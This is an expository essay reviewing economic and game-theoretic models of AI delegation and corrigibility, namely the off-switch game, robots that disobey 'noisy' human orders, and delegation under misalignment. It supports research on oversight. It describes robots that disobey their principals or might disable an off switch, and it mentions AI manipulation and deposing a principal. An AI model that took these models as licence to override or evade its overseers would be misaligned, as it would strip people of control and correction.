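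Hanson disagreed, arguing that real principals are often unaware of what their agents can do. If the standard models missed a large part of real agency problems, he said, economists would have good reason to fill the gap. He added that a model can be useful even when its conclusions follow quickly from its assumptions, as with supply and demand. He also complained that critics can dismiss any theory by calling its assumptions unproven. This complaint misses part of the objection, which concerns a specific assumption. A model in which both parties reason perfectly provides no evidence about a difference in their reasoning ability, however well it describes ordinary employment.

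Carlier and Davidson were more hopeful about models that estimate how much rent AI agents could earn. Complex tasks and difficult monitoring would raise it, while competition could lower it, since an AI system is much easier to copy than a trained worker. History might also provide some evidence. One participant in a related discussion pointed out that if advisers deposed child monarchs no more often than adult ones, the gap in wisdom between monarch and adviser might not matter much. But the gap between a child and a minister could be too small to tell us much about a superintelligent agent.

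### A principal who can't pay attention to everything

At least one later model has the structure that Dai asked for. Mu, Zheng and Trott (2022), in *Solving Dynamic Principal-Agent Problems with a Rationally Inattentive Principal*, simulate a manager who finds it costly to pay attention and employees who respond as well as they can to the wages on offer. The manager maximizes

profit − λ × information used,

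where λ is the cost of each bit of information. If good and bad results are equally likely, a manager who always pays differently for them uses one bit. A manager who pays the same whatever happens uses none.

When a manager and an employee interact once, a manager with a positive attention cost offers simpler wage schemes and earns lower profits, and the employee is better off. Christiano's critics and supporters would both expect the agent to gain from the principal's limits in this way. But with several employees over a longer period, the effect depends on what the manager ignores. Inattention to output closes the pay gaps between more and less able employees. Inattention to effort hurts employees, because it leads them to work harder essentially for free.

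These results don't settle the dispute. The manager chooses optimally what to ignore, and the employees can't do anything the model hasn't allowed for. Such a manager might overpay, but would never face the surprise that worries Bostrom and Yudkowsky. Mu and colleagues credit the economist James Mirrlees with a 1976 analysis of a principal who finds it costly to assess output accurately, though they describe its insights as mostly qualitative. *Limited intelligence and performance-based compensation* (2021) limits what both the principal and the agent know, so it doesn't isolate the effect of a gap between them.

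Others have since applied the principal-agent framework to AI directly. Kolt (2026), in *Governing AI Agents*, combines it with the common law of agency to analyse AI systems that carry out complex tasks with little human involvement. *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (2026) recommends the framework for systems in which several AI agents have different information and may have their own goals.

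### When to let an erring principal decide

The dispute concerns agents whose goals differ from their principal's. But even an optimizer with exactly the same goals as its principal may have a reason to ignore her if it expects her to make a mistake.

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) studies this problem with a robot that is considering some action. The robot cares only about the action's value to a certain person, but isn't sure what that value is. The person knows the value but can't fully explain her preferences to the robot. The robot can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for her to either let it go ahead or switch it off. Switching off is worth 0.

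Suppose the action is worth +1 with probability 0.6 and −1 with probability 0.4. Acting at once is worth 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 on average. If the person never makes mistakes, waiting is worth 0.6, because she allows the action when it is good and stops it when it is bad. If she makes the wrong decision with probability e in either case, waiting is worth

0.6 × (1 − e) − 0.4 × e = 0.6 − e.

The robot should therefore wait only if e is below 0.4. If it acted at once, it would be wrong 40% of the time, and when the stakes are equal either way, the party that makes fewer mistakes should decide.

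Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that a robot never loses by waiting for a perfectly rational person to allow or stop an action, whatever the robot believes about the action. It strictly gains if it thinks the action could be either good or bad, because her decision gives it information and it has no reason to carry out an action she would stop.

A more confident robot tolerates fewer mistakes from the person it might wait for. If it is 90% sure that the action is good, acting is worth 0.8 and waiting is worth 0.9 − e, so it will wait only for someone who is wrong less than 10% of the time. If it is certain, it won't wait for anyone who might be wrong. Sometimes we would want this. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which shouldn't give the toddler an off switch.

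If the person follows the Boltzmann response, she allows an action worth U with probability 1/(1 + exp(−βU)). In the example with a 60% chance of success, the robot should wait if β is above about 0.41. More generally, suppose the robot's uncertainty about the value follows a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ². The gain from waiting, compared with the robot's best choice on its own, is then

σ² × s − |μ| × c.

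Here s is the average rate at which the person's probability of allowing the action rises with the action's value, and c is the probability that she overrules the robot's best guess. The robot gains most when it is very uncertain about the value and her decisions respond strongly to it. If lightning triggers the switch at random, s is zero, so the robot has no reason to leave the switch working.

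### Which mistakes matter

A person's mistakes needn't follow the Boltzmann formula. For example, she might be too cautious and stop many good actions while almost never allowing a bad one. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game* (Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues, 2017) allows for any pattern of errors and any beliefs about the action's value. It treats an erring person as a rational player who sometimes wants the opposite of what is good for her, much like the anti-rational planner in Armstrong and Mindermann's argument.

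The robot's best choice then depends on five numbers: the probability that the action is good, its average value when good and when bad, and the person's probability of deciding correctly in each case. Suppose an action has a 95% chance of being worth +1 and a 5% chance of being worth −10. Acting at once is worth 0.95 − 0.5 = 0.45. Suppose also that the person stops every bad action but also 40% of the good ones. She is wrong 38% of the time, compared with 5% for a robot that always acts. But waiting for her is worth 0.95 × 0.6 = 0.57, so the robot should still wait, because each of her mistakes loses only 1, while each of the robot's loses 10.

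A designer could try to make a robot defer more by making it less confident than its evidence justifies, but this lowers the robot's average payoff. If the evidence supports 90% confidence and the person errs 20% of the time, a well-calibrated robot acts at once and gets 0.8 on average, while a robot that is only 60% confident waits and gets 0.7. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show in simulations that this loss grows when the robot has more actions to choose from. They conclude that an overconfident robot will be hard to correct and an underconfident one will be ineffective.

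The game also leaves out some reasons a robot might resist correction. The person's decision is the robot's only source of information about the value of the action. If it had another, the robot might disable the switch, consult that source, and then decide for itself. The game also assumes that the person knows exactly what the action is worth to her. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) extends the model to partial observation, which is more realistic when a human supervises a system that knows things she doesn't.

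### Obedience over many decisions

A robot that works for someone for a long time can use her earlier orders to judge whether the latest one is a mistake. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) studies a person who gives an order in every round and a robot that may do something else. This robot faces new options each round, unlike the one that fetched lunch from a fixed menu, so it has to learn how much she cares about features such as price or speed and can't just count how often she has asked for each option.

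If a person makes random errors in her orders, a robot with a correct model of her does better by acting on its best estimate of her preferences than by always obeying. Suppose she would always be better off by 1 with the cheaper of two options, but orders it only 73% of the time. A robot that always obeys loses 0.27 per round on average, while one that has learned her preferences loses nothing but disobeys in 27% of rounds. Milli and colleagues prove that the best robot always obeys only if the person is perfectly rational. The less rational she is, the more a robot can eventually gain by disobeying, but the longer it takes to learn what she wants.

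The gain depends on the robot's model being right. Suppose three routes differ in price and travel time. One is cheap and fast, one is average on both, and one is expensive and slow. The passenger orders the average route because it has the best view. If the robot's model includes only price and time, no set of preferences makes the average route the unique best choice, so the robot treats the order as a mistake, however many times the passenger repeats it.

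In simulations with ten options per round, robots that were missing features disobeyed too often and could do worse than robots that always obeyed. Robots that considered irrelevant features obeyed more than necessary but still did better than those that always obeyed. Milli and colleagues infer that designers should err on the side of including too many features. Misjudging the person's noise level did much less harm, at least for a robot that acts on the preferences that make her past orders most likely. Such a robot takes the same actions whatever noise level it assumes, because a wrong assumption only rescales the preferences it infers.

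This robot can also test its own model. It obeys the first ten orders and checks whether an estimate based on each order alone would have led it to do the same thing. If the model is complete, the estimate should nearly always do so. If it often doesn't, the robot is probably missing something the person cares about, and it goes on obeying. In the simulations, this rule improved results when features were missing and did no harm otherwise. Milli and colleagues want robots eventually to decide for themselves when to obey, but think robots should err on the side of obedience until their models are better.

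### How much should the principal delegate?

These models assume that the robot is on the person's side. A principal deciding whether to delegate a decision to an agent can't be sure that the agent is on hers. In *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (Herrmann, Qian and colleagues, 2025), her choice depends on three things: how closely the agent's values match hers (alignment), how good its beliefs are (accuracy), and which decisions it can access (reach). In this framework she reasons perfectly but knows less than the agent and has fewer options, so her limits are milder than those of the people in the off-switch game.

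Misalignment can cancel out an advantage in accuracy. In one of the paper's examples, Alice can open a box that is equally likely to contain −5, 3 or 8, or leave it shut and get 0. She opens it and gets 2 on average. Bob can rule out one of the two wrong values before deciding. If he shared her values, he would get her 2.33 on average by leaving the box shut when the two remaining values average below 0. But if Bob gets either 4 more or 3 less than Alice from an open box, with equal probability, he sometimes opens a box that she would be better off leaving shut, and sometimes leaves one shut that she would be better off opening. Her average then falls to 1.92, slightly less than the 2 she gets by deciding for herself.

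Alice might still delegate to Bob if he can access more boxes than she can. Suppose she has access to three boxes, with average payoffs of 2, 0 and −1.67, and will face one of them at random. She would leave the last one shut, so she expects 0.67. Bob has the same beliefs and values, but can also access two boxes with average payoffs of 2.5 and 5. If he is equally likely to face any of the five, Alice expects 1.9 from delegating. She would gain even if he charged a fee of 1.

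Herrmann and colleagues compare such options with a score that subtracts an agent's gains from its losses, so a lower score is better. Another of their examples shows that the score must be used with care. A cautious Bob who can rule out one wrong value decides whether to open a box that contains −$400, $25, $100 or $225, and his fee is $50. By their score, Alice should delegate to him, but she would lose about $2 on average, even if she owed the fee only when he opened the box. She would lose nothing by leaving it shut. Delegating scores better because Bob avoids losses that his own fee has made larger. Without the fee, delegating would earn her about $23.

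### One task or everything

A principal who delegates everything must be willing to let the agent make any decision that might come up. When the two share the same values, this requires what Herrmann and colleagues call "total trust", which means that whenever the principal learns that the agent expects some quantity to be at least a certain amount, she must expect at least that much too.

If their values may differ, the requirement is stricter still. Once she knows what the agent believes and wants, she must agree with its ranking of any two actions. Otherwise, one of the decisions she has handed over could be between two actions that she would rank differently from the agent.

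A principal can delegate a single kind of decision under much weaker conditions. Suppose she thinks rain is 50% likely. She will be offered a ticket that pays $1 if it rains, but she doesn't yet know the price. Her agent shares her values but makes forecasts that are far too timid, saying 60% when rain is certain and 40% when rain is impossible. At a price of 50 cents, the agent buys only when it is going to rain. This earns her an average of 25 cents, compared with zero if she decided alone. At 30 cents the agent always buys, and at 90 cents it never does, just as she would without a forecast. Delegating therefore doesn't hurt her at any price.

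But she and the agent still disagree. When the agent forecasts 60%, she knows that rain is certain and would pay 90 cents, while the agent would refuse. Suppose she could also choose a standing order to buy at 90 cents whenever the forecast is 60%. It would earn her 5 cents on average, but the agent would turn it down, so she should make that decision herself. As the range of possible decisions widens, more of these disagreements matter.

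Hanson's child monarch could therefore reasonably let a skilled adviser manage the treasury without giving him the army. She would still need to know what managing the treasury lets him do. Herrmann and colleagues point out that an AI system may have options that people lack, such as sophisticated manipulation, and that this greater reach can make delegation much worse if those options are bad for the principal.

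She could also learn from experience by delegating some decisions, making others herself and comparing the results. In preliminary simulations by Herrmann and colleagues, a standard bandit algorithm moved towards the best delegation policy this way. They add that trial and error becomes less useful as the stakes rise. A monarch can replace an adviser who wastes a year's taxes, but she may not be able to recover if an adviser uses the army to depose her.
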